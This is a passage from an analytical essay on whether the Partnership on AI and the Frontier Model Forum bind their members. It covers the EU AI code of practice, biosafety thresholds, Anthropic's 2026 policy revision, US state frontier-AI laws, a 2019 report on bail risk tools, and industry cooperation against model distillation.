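A defender of the Partnership could say that these tests leave out the ways its voluntary guidance can become the text of binding rules. A government department might require its AI suppliers by contract to follow a guideline, a standards body might adopt it, or a legislature might put it into law. All of this is compatible with political CSR, because rules adopted by a public authority gain a legitimacy that a private body would struggle to give them.

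The Partnership's 2024 report lists citations of its work by the US departments of Labor and State, by two other federal agencies, and in three documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, includes the Partnership's foundation model guidance in its catalogue of tools. But a citation may mean only that an official found a document useful, and NIST's own guidance on AI is voluntary. The Partnership does not point to any government contract that requires following its guidance.

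A better example is the European Union's AI Act, which places legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI (roughly, foundation models). A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out that companies that refuse to sign the code are still bound by the Act and must show their compliance in some other way. A Partnership recommendation adopted in the code would therefore carry far more weight than it had in the Partnership's own documents.

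*Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* says that the Partnership on AI contributed to all four working groups, commented on several drafts and saw "most of our recommendations reflected" in the final text. The Partnership welcomes the code's standard form for documenting models, external evaluation of some of the most powerful models, and monitoring and incident reporting after release. All of these resemble its earlier recommendations.

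The code's resemblance to the Partnership's proposals is weak evidence of influence. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, and many of them probably wanted the same things. The Act already required documentation and the reporting of serious incidents, so the code would have covered both without the Partnership. In its account, the Partnership does not compare a clause from an early draft with its own proposal and the revised clause. That comparison would be the obvious way to support the claim, and it is still possible because the drafts were published.

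The Partnership still wants more guidance on what companies should disclose to the public, more detail on external evaluations, and legal protection for the people who carry them out. Under the code, companies give information mostly to regulators and to businesses that build on the models. So the Partnership seems to have got less of what it wanted on public disclosure, the part that would let affected people judge a company for themselves.

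Companies could also reach the drafters without going through the Partnership. Shortly before the final text appeared, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the European Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access. The Partnership's account could still be correct, since a code can include many of its recommendations and be weaker than earlier drafts. But with such access, a company could support a recommendation in the Partnership's working group and oppose the same idea in Brussels, and the Partnership has no rule against that.

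## Whether the Frontier Model Forum's outputs bind its members

The Frontier Model Forum is in a better position to bind companies than the Partnership is, because a rule that all six of its members accepted would cover much of the industry. The Forum does not appear to have adopted such a rule. It publishes briefs that nobody has to follow, sets conditions for joining, and runs an information-sharing agreement under which each member decides what to share. State legislatures now make the rules with the most force over its members.

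### What a brief commits a company to

By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports. Eight of the briefs have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in their titles. Those labels are honest in a young field, but a preliminary taxonomy contains hardly anything that a company could breach. The stated aim of the Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) was to "advance and inform public understanding".

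Many of these documents concern frontier AI frameworks, the published policies in which developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches them.

The closest thing to a common rule is the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). The Forum compared its members' frameworks and found that they use slight variations of one core threshold: whether a model, compared with other available resources, can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. It called this an emerging industry consensus.

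The brief is much less definite about what a company should do once a model reaches that point, stating only that the model's capabilities "may require further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards". A company could run one more assessment and then release the model unchanged without going against the brief. The Forum had a scientific reason for this caution, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials, which a chatbot can't supply. But the brief names no safeguard that a company must add and no level of risk at which it must hold a model back.

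The word "significantly" leaves even more open. The Forum acknowledged that developers "must still exercise judgment" about how much help is acceptable, and that this makes it hard to compare companies. The members' own thresholds, as the Forum summarised them in May 2025, differ in ways that could matter:

| Company | Whom the model would help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Publicly available research and tools |
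| Anthropic | People with a basic scientific or technical background | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An attacker with few resources | None given in the summary |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Publicly available research and tools |
| Microsoft | At the "high" level, someone with a scientific or technical education; at the "critical" level, someone with little skill | None given in the summary |
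| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |

Public tools have improved since 2021, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Amazon's. The Forum discussed this problem and left it unresolved. A fixed baseline year stops companies from excusing a dangerous model by pointing to other dangerous tools, but it may become unrealistic over time. The six companies therefore agree on which danger to watch for but have not agreed on a threshold for it.

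These thresholds have affected conduct, though each company's own policy gave them their force. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had activated stronger safeguards in May 2025, the month of the Forum's brief, as a precaution because it could not tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it cannot make a strong argument that the risk is low, but the results do not prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models came out before it finished. A company that wants to obey the consensus threshold may therefore not know when it applies.

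The brief mostly describes what the Forum's members do separately rather than setting a common threshold, since the companies had already written their frameworks. But the Forum probably has some influence on those frameworks too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) lists conversations through the Forum among the company's reasons for prioritising certain dangers. Anthropic also planned to share with the Forum a confidential list of the weapons-related capabilities that would lead it to add safeguards. Outsiders cannot see how such conversations affect a framework. The Forum named academia, industry and government as participants in the expert discussions behind its biosafety brief, but did not mention civil-society organisations.

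On the scale set out earlier, the brief fails on enforcement. It also fails on efficacy, because it recommends little that the members were not already doing.

### Conditions for joining

The membership criteria use stronger language. An applicant must give the Frontier Model Forum evidence that its safety reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". Because this requirement also uses the word "may", a company can satisfy it with a process that has never stopped a release.

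The published criteria also contain no procedure for rechecking members after they join, or for suspending or expelling them. The only condition with a stated duration is the three-year commitment to take part and pay. The criteria begin "Member firms must", which suggests a continuing duty, and the Forum may well have expulsion rules in unpublished bylaws. But the board would presumably have to decide whether a member had fallen short, and it consists of that member and five of its competitors. The Fair Labor Association, by contrast, can put a company under special review, and its board includes outsiders.

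### The information-sharing agreement

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers to settle the agreement's scope. During that period, the Forum tested the idea on public material. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), the Forum notified researchers at the other companies.

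The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that an attacker could exploit, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt a model's training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers might be and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern** are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with chemical or biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

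Sharing information is voluntary for members of the Frontier Model Forum. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, describes an agreement that "enables signatories to share information". A member that discovers a jailbreak affecting its competitors can apparently withhold it without breaching the agreement.

The agreement probably binds companies that receive information more than those that share it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all concerned with safety and security, such as improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. This restriction makes commercial sense, because a company would be foolish to describe its weaknesses to competitors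 that were free to use the information to win its customers.

The reported results are encouraging but vague. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum said that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said it had also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance on how models should answer dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. By May it claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not name an improvement or give any figures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had found in November 2025 that the details of implementation and use were unclear, and the Forum's later updates add little that an outsider could check.

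The Forum plans to test the arrangement with other frontier developers and is exploring what it could share with governments. Adding developers would improve coverage considerably. If six companies fix a flaw but a seventh has never heard of it, an attacker can still exploit it in the seventh company's model.

Some of the secrecy is justified. A working method for getting weapons advice out of a model could help people who want to do harm, and even a description of how companies test for such advice can give them ideas. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* therefore divides test results into those companies should publish, those they should share only with trusted experts, and those they should keep private.

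The Forum gives another reason for confidentiality, which needs more scrutiny. In its May 2026 brief, it argued that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear that it will expose them to regulatory penalties, legal liability or competitive disadvantage. This prediction is very likely right. The Forum recommended designing sharing arrangements so that taking part does not inadvertently trigger a duty to report to the authorities. Yet this kind of secrecy protects the company directly and the public only indirectly, through the extra candour it might produce. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much members tell each other, which the public cannot see. In slides with the same title for a NIST workshop that month, the Forum said that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting.

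The Forum could publish how many items members shared, how many of the six companies contributed, and how long recipients took to fix a serious flaw, all without helping an attacker. Readers could then see whether one company does most of the sharing while the others mainly receive. For now, the agreement gets partial grades on coverage and efficacy. Its enforcement is graded "not shown" because the Forum does not appear to have published the text, although an agreement with no duty to share leaves little to enforce against a company that shares nothing.

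### Anthropic's change of policy

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a safety commitment it had made on its own, which is a test of whether Forum membership makes a company keep its promises.

In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It wrote that "we will pause training" if a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security and that security was not yet in place. If a model already in use lacked the necessary safeguards and no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw it.

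A footnote in Anthropic's policy weakened all of this. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards and created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures include security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a highly capable model. The company wrote of these measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

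An appendix covers three situations that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.
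- If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

For now, a "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, which is a demanding standard. The appendix also leaves a large gap. If one careless competitor is close behind, neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe. A company would be under most pressure to cut corners in that situation.

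Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not commit it to pausing. In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still included the appendix on competitors.

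The change was smaller than "Anthropic drops its safety pledge" suggests. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic lowered no safeguard already in use and that the old footnote had made every commitment conditional in principle. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, had already called the company's presentation misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause. Anthropic also now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals against which it grades itself, and it must obtain an outside review of a risk report in certain cases.

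Still, Anthropic gave up something of value. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if others were careless, while the new one starts lower and adds stronger safeguards if others do or if Anthropic has a clear lead. They disliked the update at first but came to view it more favourably, in particular because they think the risk reports and published goals add significant value and help make up for what Anthropic dropped. On balance, they also think a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it won't follow in practice. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's candour, but it also implies that the earlier promise would probably not have held once it became burdensome.

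The Forum does not appear to have responded in public. No brief, report or news item that it listed up to July 2026 mentions the change in its title. Members may have discussed it privately, but the Forum had nothing to enforce, because its criteria require a review process that may delay a deployment, and Anthropic still has one. Anthropic also did not need other members to agree to the new policy. Its chief executive and safety officer proposed the policy, and its board approved it after consulting a trust that the company describes as an external body.

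Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which each developer might accept a slower pace if the others did too but would lose ground by slowing down alone. This explanation makes the Forum's silence more striking, because five of Anthropic's main competitors sit on the Forum's board. The Forum is probably better placed than any other private body to arrange a joint commitment among the six companies.

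Competition law gives the Forum a respectable excuse for not binding its members. Rival companies that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust rules, whatever their motives. But those rules are a weaker objection to collecting evidence about each member's safeguards. Anthropic has made promises that depend on what its competitors do, and it acknowledged that it will often lack the information to tell whether those conditions apply. If the Forum arranged independent checks of its members' safeguards, Anthropic's promises would become much easier to invoke, and other members could make similar ones. In its policy, Anthropic instead looks to regulation for such checks in the long run, and to independent auditors or standards bodies sooner. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes plans for such a body.

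### From a promise in Seoul to state law

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each written a framework before governments and companies met at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. There, 16 companies, including all six of the Forum's members, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

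Anthropic's 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with that last promise. The company might reply that the commitments let each signatory set its own thresholds, and so take competitors' conduct into account. No one has the power to settle the argument, because the commitments set no penalty and don't appoint anyone to judge compliance. They did help to spread the use of such frameworks. Williams and Freund count 12 companies that have them, and say that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

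Three American states now require large developers to have one. The New York and California details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those on the Illinois audits come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
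| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

California's law requires large developers to publish their own frameworks and follow them, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law therefore subjects the Forum's members to an outside authority and to consequences for noncompliance, neither of which the Forum provides. The fine is small for companies of this size, so the prospect of a public lawsuit probably matters more.

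But the company still writes the framework and can change it. SB 53 lets a developer make a material change as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's February announcement, with its long explanation, is roughly what the law requires. Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote to meet its legal duties. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may therefore fall outside the statute, though a court could disagree.

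Illinois addresses a different weakness by requiring someone other than the developer to check. The audit's independence will depend partly on who chooses and pays the auditor. If the developer does, the audit is only second-party monitoring on Mena and Palazzo's scale.

### Whether a legislature can make the companies' rules legitimate

Anthropic had hoped its policy would inform legislation and counts these laws as a success for the policy, but they are a mixed result by the standards of political CSR.

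Legislators are elected and debate in public, and anyone who dislikes the outcome can campaign to change it. No industry board can offer the public this kind of accountability. The legislators also added fines, deadlines for reporting incidents, protection for whistleblowers and, in Illinois, audits to what the companies had written, which is good evidence that the states used their own judgement about what the public needed. A company's published commitments are also more credible now that the law requires it to keep them than when it could break them without penalty.

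The laws give much less public authority to the thresholds themselves. The states require a developer to have a framework and set thresholds, but they let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. No elected official has decided how much help with a biological weapon counts as "significant". Legislators could reasonably leave experts to measure how much a model helps, but how much help to tolerate is a value judgement, and it was the part of the decision for which the companies most needed outside authority. People in the rest of the world, who face the same risk from the same models, had no representative in any of the three legislatures.

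SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they approach incorporating "industry-consensus best practices", along with national and international standards, into their frameworks. The Forum's briefs are an obvious place to look for such practices, and the biosafety brief uses the word "consensus". A developer does not have to adopt the Forum's threshold, but one that does can tell a regulator that it followed the kind of source the statute mentions.

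This weakens the best excuse for the Forum's closed membership, which was that its briefs had little force. A legislature could itself set the threshold for biological risk, which would give the public a say. It could also accept industry guidance only from bodies that publish their drafts and answer objections, which the Forum does not appear to do for its briefs.

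## Deliberation about values or coordination of industry positions

Neither body makes companies follow its guidance, but discussion can still change what a company does by changing how it sees its duties. Political CSR depends heavily on this possibility. The Partnership shows some evidence of real argument about values, mostly on subjects where its largest partners had little to lose. The Forum has kept to subjects on which its members already agree.

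### The 2019 report on bail

In 2018 California passed Senate Bill 10 to replace cash bail with risk assessment tools. These are statistical models that use facts such as age and criminal record to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. A high score can keep someone in jail who has not been convicted. The law prompted the Partnership on AI's first research report, *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, published in April 2019.

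Partnership on AI staff wrote the 2019 report on algorithmic risk assessment tools in the US criminal justice system, with suggestions or text from 30 to 40 of the Partnership's 80-odd members. Peter Eckersley, who helped convene the group that worked on the report, recalls on his website that the group included data scientists, social scientists and lawyers from both large technology companies and civil society.

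An overwhelming majority of the contributing experts thought that existing tools were not ready to help decide whether to detain someone without an individual hearing. The report lists ten requirements. For example, a tool should show how uncertain its predictions are, and governments should refuse any tool whose maker keeps its workings secret. Alice Xiang, a researcher at the Partnership, told VentureBeat that no available tool met the requirements.

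Members of the Partnership on AI disagreed on whether a better tool could ever justify detaining someone without a hearing. According to VentureBeat, some thought that nobody could remove the bias from historical data, while others thought an algorithm could do better than biased judges. Some objections would remain however much the tools improved. A risk score is based partly on what people similar to the defendant did, and the report treats it as a fundamental question whether that is ever a fair reason to jail someone.

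The Partnership published this disagreement about values. Its report states that members had no consensus, and a footnote cites a joint statement by 115 civil rights and technology groups that wanted evidentiary hearings before any pretrial detention. But the report does not attribute either view to a particular company, and Xiang declined to name the organisations that had contributed, so readers cannot tell whether the disagreement divided companies from campaigners.

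The contributors also discussed what to compare the tools with, and the report describes four options: perfect fairness, the most fairness that the available data allow, current practice, and other reforms. A tool may compare well with a biased judge but poorly with a scheme that helps defendants travel to court. Participants widely thought that other reforms were the right comparison. This is a good sign of deliberation, because that comparison moved the discussion from how to improve the tools to whether a state should use them at all.

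The people these tools score had a much smaller part. The Partnership presented the report as the views of researchers in its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019). Civil rights groups contributed, but the report does not mention consulting anyone who had been in jail awaiting trial.

There is no sign that any company changed its position. The philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures, a leading backer of pretrial risk assessment tools, did welcome the report. In its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), it agreed with the report's principles but continued to defend tools that researchers had validated. The Partnership probably did not change Arnold Ventures' mind, because, according to the report, the organisation's own principles already included parts of the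 same position.

### Ochigame's charge

Rodrigo Ochigame gave a much less flattering account of this work in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). He had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, which belonged to the Partnership. He distinguished three ways to govern a technology: voluntary principles, laws that require technical adjustments without much cost to profits, and laws that restrict or ban its use. He argued that companies accept the first two but oppose the third, and that their promotion of "ethical AI" was a lobbying effort to keep the debate away from restrictions and bans.

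His evidence about the Partnership concerns the same California law. In November 2018, staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the state's Judicial Council, which had to address bias in the tools. The staff wrote that "there is room to impact this legislation". Ochigame and three colleagues objected the next month because their research had led them to oppose the tools altogether.

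One colleague wrote that the draft lent support to the tools by treating their flaws as a technical problem that better data could fix. Another complained that neither the ACLU nor MIT "nor any non-profit has any power in PAI". Joichi Ito, the lab's director, told a hedge fund manager that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say". Ochigame urged Ito to leave the Partnership publicly, but the lab stayed.

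The staff responded to the criticism by adding a sentence to the final statement, noting that many experts believed a risk score alone could never justify detention without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession". He said it was easy to make because none of the Partnership's major companies sold tools for pretrial decisions, whereas Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft all worked on facial recognition.

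### How well the charge fits the evidence

Ochigame was right that the Partnership wanted to influence the law. The Partnership's own report traces the project to Senate Bill 10. The founders had said in 2016 that the Partnership did not intend to lobby, and Ochigame accepted that this work might not meet the legal definition of lobbying. But his account shows that the staff saw an opportunity to affect legislation and tried to use it.

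He also claimed that the Partnership's recommendations consistently suited companies, but the published report fits this claim less well. In it, the Partnership tells governments to reject trade secrecy and to ask whether some other reform would work better. An organisation that only wanted to protect the market for algorithms would be unlikely to do this. But the Partnership also sets "minimum requirements" for responsible use, which suggests that responsible use is possible, and it does not endorse the campaigners' view that such use is impossible. In Ochigame's terms, the report falls between technical adjustment and restriction.

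The evidence that companies did the steering is thin. The emails Ochigame quotes criticise drafts from the Partnership's staff, and none shows a company asking for a change. Ito's "they" could refer to the staff, the companies or other partners. Ochigame was also a party to the dispute and, as he disclosed, had volunteered for a prison-abolition group that opposed the tools. His quotations are still useful evidence, but they give one side of the correspondence.

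His remark about markets is the most useful part of the argument because it can be tested against other cases. If commercial interests limit what the Partnership will say, it should speak freely about products that its large partners do not sell and avoid taking positions on those that they do. The few cases so far fit this prediction. The Partnership opposed the use of PATTERN, the federal prison tool, but took no position on facial recognition. It therefore deserves only limited credit for the 2019 report, which shows that it can argue about values when no major partner's revenue is at stake.

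The report partly meets the standard of consensual orientation. Staff changed a text in response to an objection and published a disagreement, but nobody has shown that a company gave anything up.

### The 2025 guidance on including affected people

The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* addresses what part the public should play when companies develop AI, an important question in political CSR. It advises developers on working with people their products affect, especially socially marginalised groups.

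Park wrote *Guidance for Inclusive AI* with a task force of 18 people from outside the Partnership's staff. At least six worked for large technology companies, two of them for IBM and one each for Apple, eBay, Google and Intel. The Apple employee was Jerremy Holland, a former chair of the Partnership's board. Other members came from universities and from groups such as Data & Society and Coworker.org. All the task force's members worked professionally in AI or digital technology, which Park acknowledges as a limitation, although most identified as members of marginalised groups. The Partnership invited public comments on a draft and held feedback sessions at Google Research.

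The guidance warns that organisations have used public participation to "ethics-wash" their work, that participants may feel pressure to approve, and that no amount of engagement can fix a product that is harmful in itself. It adds that, in an ideal world, affected communities would have "the decision-making authority to reject harmful technologies".

The Partnership then gives up most of this ideal. It observes that "these are not our current circumstances" and that fully empowering marginalised participants "may not be an option", since a company would have to hand over some of its authority. There is a practical case for this, because a company that will never give outsiders a veto might still accept advice about paying participants or finding an accessible venue. But the most important value question in the guidance is whether a company may go ahead when the people it would harm object.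 The Partnership mostly treated the companies' power as a constraint to work around, though it could have set out their reasons for keeping it and the advocates' replies, much as it recorded the disagreement over detention in 2019.

Some of the advice would still require a company to give something up. A developer should have a process for deciding what to do if participants identify a clear and direct harm, with withdrawal from the project among the options. It should also tell participants which of their suggestions it will not adopt. The Partnership could usefully follow this last rule too. Park thanks commenters by name, but in her account of the process she does not say what they objected to or which objections the Partnership rejected.

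At the launch, the Partnership on AI's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said the guidance "lays out a new standard for tech development". The announcement names no company that had adopted it. Employees of Apple and Google may have taken the ideas back to work, but a change of policy at either company would be much better evidence that the discussion had persuaded someone.

### What the Forum leaves off its agenda

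The Frontier Model Forum focuses on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, which leaves out many of the Partnership's subjects, including discrimination, working conditions and manipulated media. It also leaves out how models should treat contested values. For example, a chatbot asked about abortion could give an opinion, set out the main arguments or decline to answer. It could describe a disputed territory in the terms of one government or the other. Each developer makes such choices when it trains a model, and the choices affect everyone who uses it.

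The Forum has good reasons to avoid these subjects. If six companies agreed on how chatbots should discuss abortion, users who disliked the answer would have fewer alternatives. The Forum also has no outsiders on its board, so it would have no good claim to settle the matter. Given its membership, a narrow agenda is therefore better than a broad one.

But narrowing the agenda to catastrophes does not remove disagreements about values. The Forum's members have worked together on how models should answer dual-use questions, such as how a virus spreads. The person asking might be a student, a vaccine researcher or, very rarely, an attacker. A stricter rule better protects the public from attackers but denies help to more students and researchers. The companies have to decide how many honest users to turn away for a given reduction in risk, and people who fear pandemics equally could disagree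 about that.

### Submissions to government

The Forum has also responded to US agencies' requests for comment. It contributed to the White House's plans for AI in March 2025 (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) and commented on a draft testing standard that September (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). It also gave its views on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

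| Date | Recipient | Subject | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Office of Science and Technology Policy, part of the White House | AI Action Plan | Investment in measuring and managing risk; American leadership on international standards; more national security testing, including voluntary evaluations by government experts |
| September 2025 | NIST | Draft standard for testing and evaluating AI | Separate guidance for general-purpose AI; use of the Forum's own reports; comparison of a model's risk with that of existing tools |
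| March 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST | Security of AI agents | Research and guidance on agents' access to tools, their interactions with one another and their resistance to malicious instructions; better evaluations |

Much of this is technical and fairly uncontroversial. In March 2026, for example, the Forum warned about agents that act harmfully, leak private data, carry hidden flaws from tampered training data, or run with unsafe settings. In the three submissions, the Forum neither asks the government to impose a binding duty on developers nor argues against one, but it does favour voluntary arrangements, which suit its members.

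The September submission is the clearest example of the Forum coordinating an industry position. In it, the Forum asked NIST to draw on reports containing "the consensus we have developed" about frontier AI frameworks, and to contribute the resulting guidance to international standards. NIST would still decide what to include, and its public process could give the standard a legitimacy that the Forum's reports lack. But the companies would have chosen the vocabulary and the starting point before anyone else could comment.

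In the same submission, the Forum recommended measuring marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. This is useful because a model that only repeats a textbook adds little danger. But the measure can also make a growing danger look acceptable. If one company has already released a dangerous model, a similar model from a second company adds less marginal risk, even though attackers now have two to choose from.

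The choice of comparison is therefore partly a choice about values. The Partnership's 2019 report argued this point openly and favored other reforms over current practice as the standard of comparison. In its advice to NIST, the Forum presented marginal risk as a matter of good evaluation. It also urged NIST to involve specialists such as virologists and biochemists, but did not suggest including representatives of the people who would bear the risk.

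### The promise not to lobby

The Forum says it does not lobby. These submissions are consistent with that in the legal sense, because the federal law on lobbying disclosure generally exempts testimony to congressional committees and replies to published requests for comment. The Forum does lobby by the broader definition that Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, used when it was founded. He said in Confino (2023), *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying.

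The Frontier Model Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, came close to policy advocacy when he testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he promised to "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures". He then recommended that policymakers strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating entirely new ones, and clarify what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also wanted clarity about when the public could see information that companies voluntarily give the government.

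These requests are modest, and Meserole made them openly, but they are also policy recommendations that would benefit the Forum or its members. The preference for existing channels favours the Forum because it already runs one. It would be more accurate to say that the Forum offers policy advice on behalf of an industry but does not lobby in the legal sense.

The hearing had a wider range of participants than the Forum's board. According to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, the other witnesses came from Google, a software security start-up and the EFF. Fagan argued in 2023 that policymakers, not companies, are responsible for preventing undue influence. Policymakers can only do that if they hear from people who have no stake in the industry's position.

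### Cooperation against the copying of models

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another so that the new model acquires similar abilities, often at a much lower cost. Companies routinely do this with their own models. The three companies call it "adversarial" when an outsider does it on a large scale in breach of their terms of service.

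OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment. The companies feared that Chinese imitations would undercut their prices, take their customers and endanger national security. A person familiar with US officials' estimates told Bloomberg that the practice was costing American developers billions of dollars in profit a year.

Meserole's testimony gives the safety argument. Distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards, so a copy might help with a cyberattack when the original would refuse. If the copy's developer lets anyone download it, neither company can cut off a user who misuses it. This serious concern would remain even if the American companies lost no money.

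The argument also applies to downloadable models trained without copying, since people can remove their safeguards too. At the same hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, warned about Chinese copies without safeguards and then called for more capable American models that developers could download and adapt. Models copied from the most advanced closed systems may well be more dangerous than those American companies choose to release, but the concern about Chinese competition clearly goes beyond the loss of safeguards.

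The Chinese government rejects the accusation. Chinese state media called the Bloomberg report evidence of American "anxiety", according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). In September a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. This reply is as self-interested as the companies' complaint, and it does not address the loss of safeguards.

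Safety, national security and profit all give the Forum's members reason to cooperate here, so the cooperation reveals little about which matters most to them. A better test would be a case where the three conflict, such as a safety measure that costs every member money and also slows American companies relative to Chinese ones. The cooperation is a clear example of coordination. The companies share an interest and need each other's information to protect it, because a copier can spread its requests across several companies. They did not have to persuade one another of anything. Customers who would benefit from cheaper models have a different interest but no representative in the Forum.

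### What antitrust law lets rivals discuss

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts treat some, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of the reason. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Sharing information about a security flaw is usually fairly safe, but an agreement to delay new models is much riskier because it could look like a limit on output.

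Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the example of a recent executive order that asked companies to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review new frontier models before release. Several developers might prefer to allow more time, but each would fear falling behind if it did so alone. If they all agreed to wait longer, they could face an antitrust claim, and courts have not been very receptive to public safety defences, even under the rule of reason.

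The uncertainty also affects what members discuss with each other. Meserole said that antitrust law had made the Forum's members take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to spot distillation, and that they had not discussed countermeasures at all. Government guidelines on collaboration between competitors offered some reassurance until the agencies withdrew them in late 2024. A company can ask the authorities for an opinion in advance, but the answer often takes months.

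A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would protect companies that share information or coordinate delays to deal with certain security risks, including help with weapons of mass destruction, the loss of human control over AI, and distillation by China and three other countries. A company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. It would also have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay, which the department could ask a court to stop. The Just Security article comes from people who helped develop the proposal and advised its sponsors, so it is advocacy for this solution as well as expert analysis of the problem.

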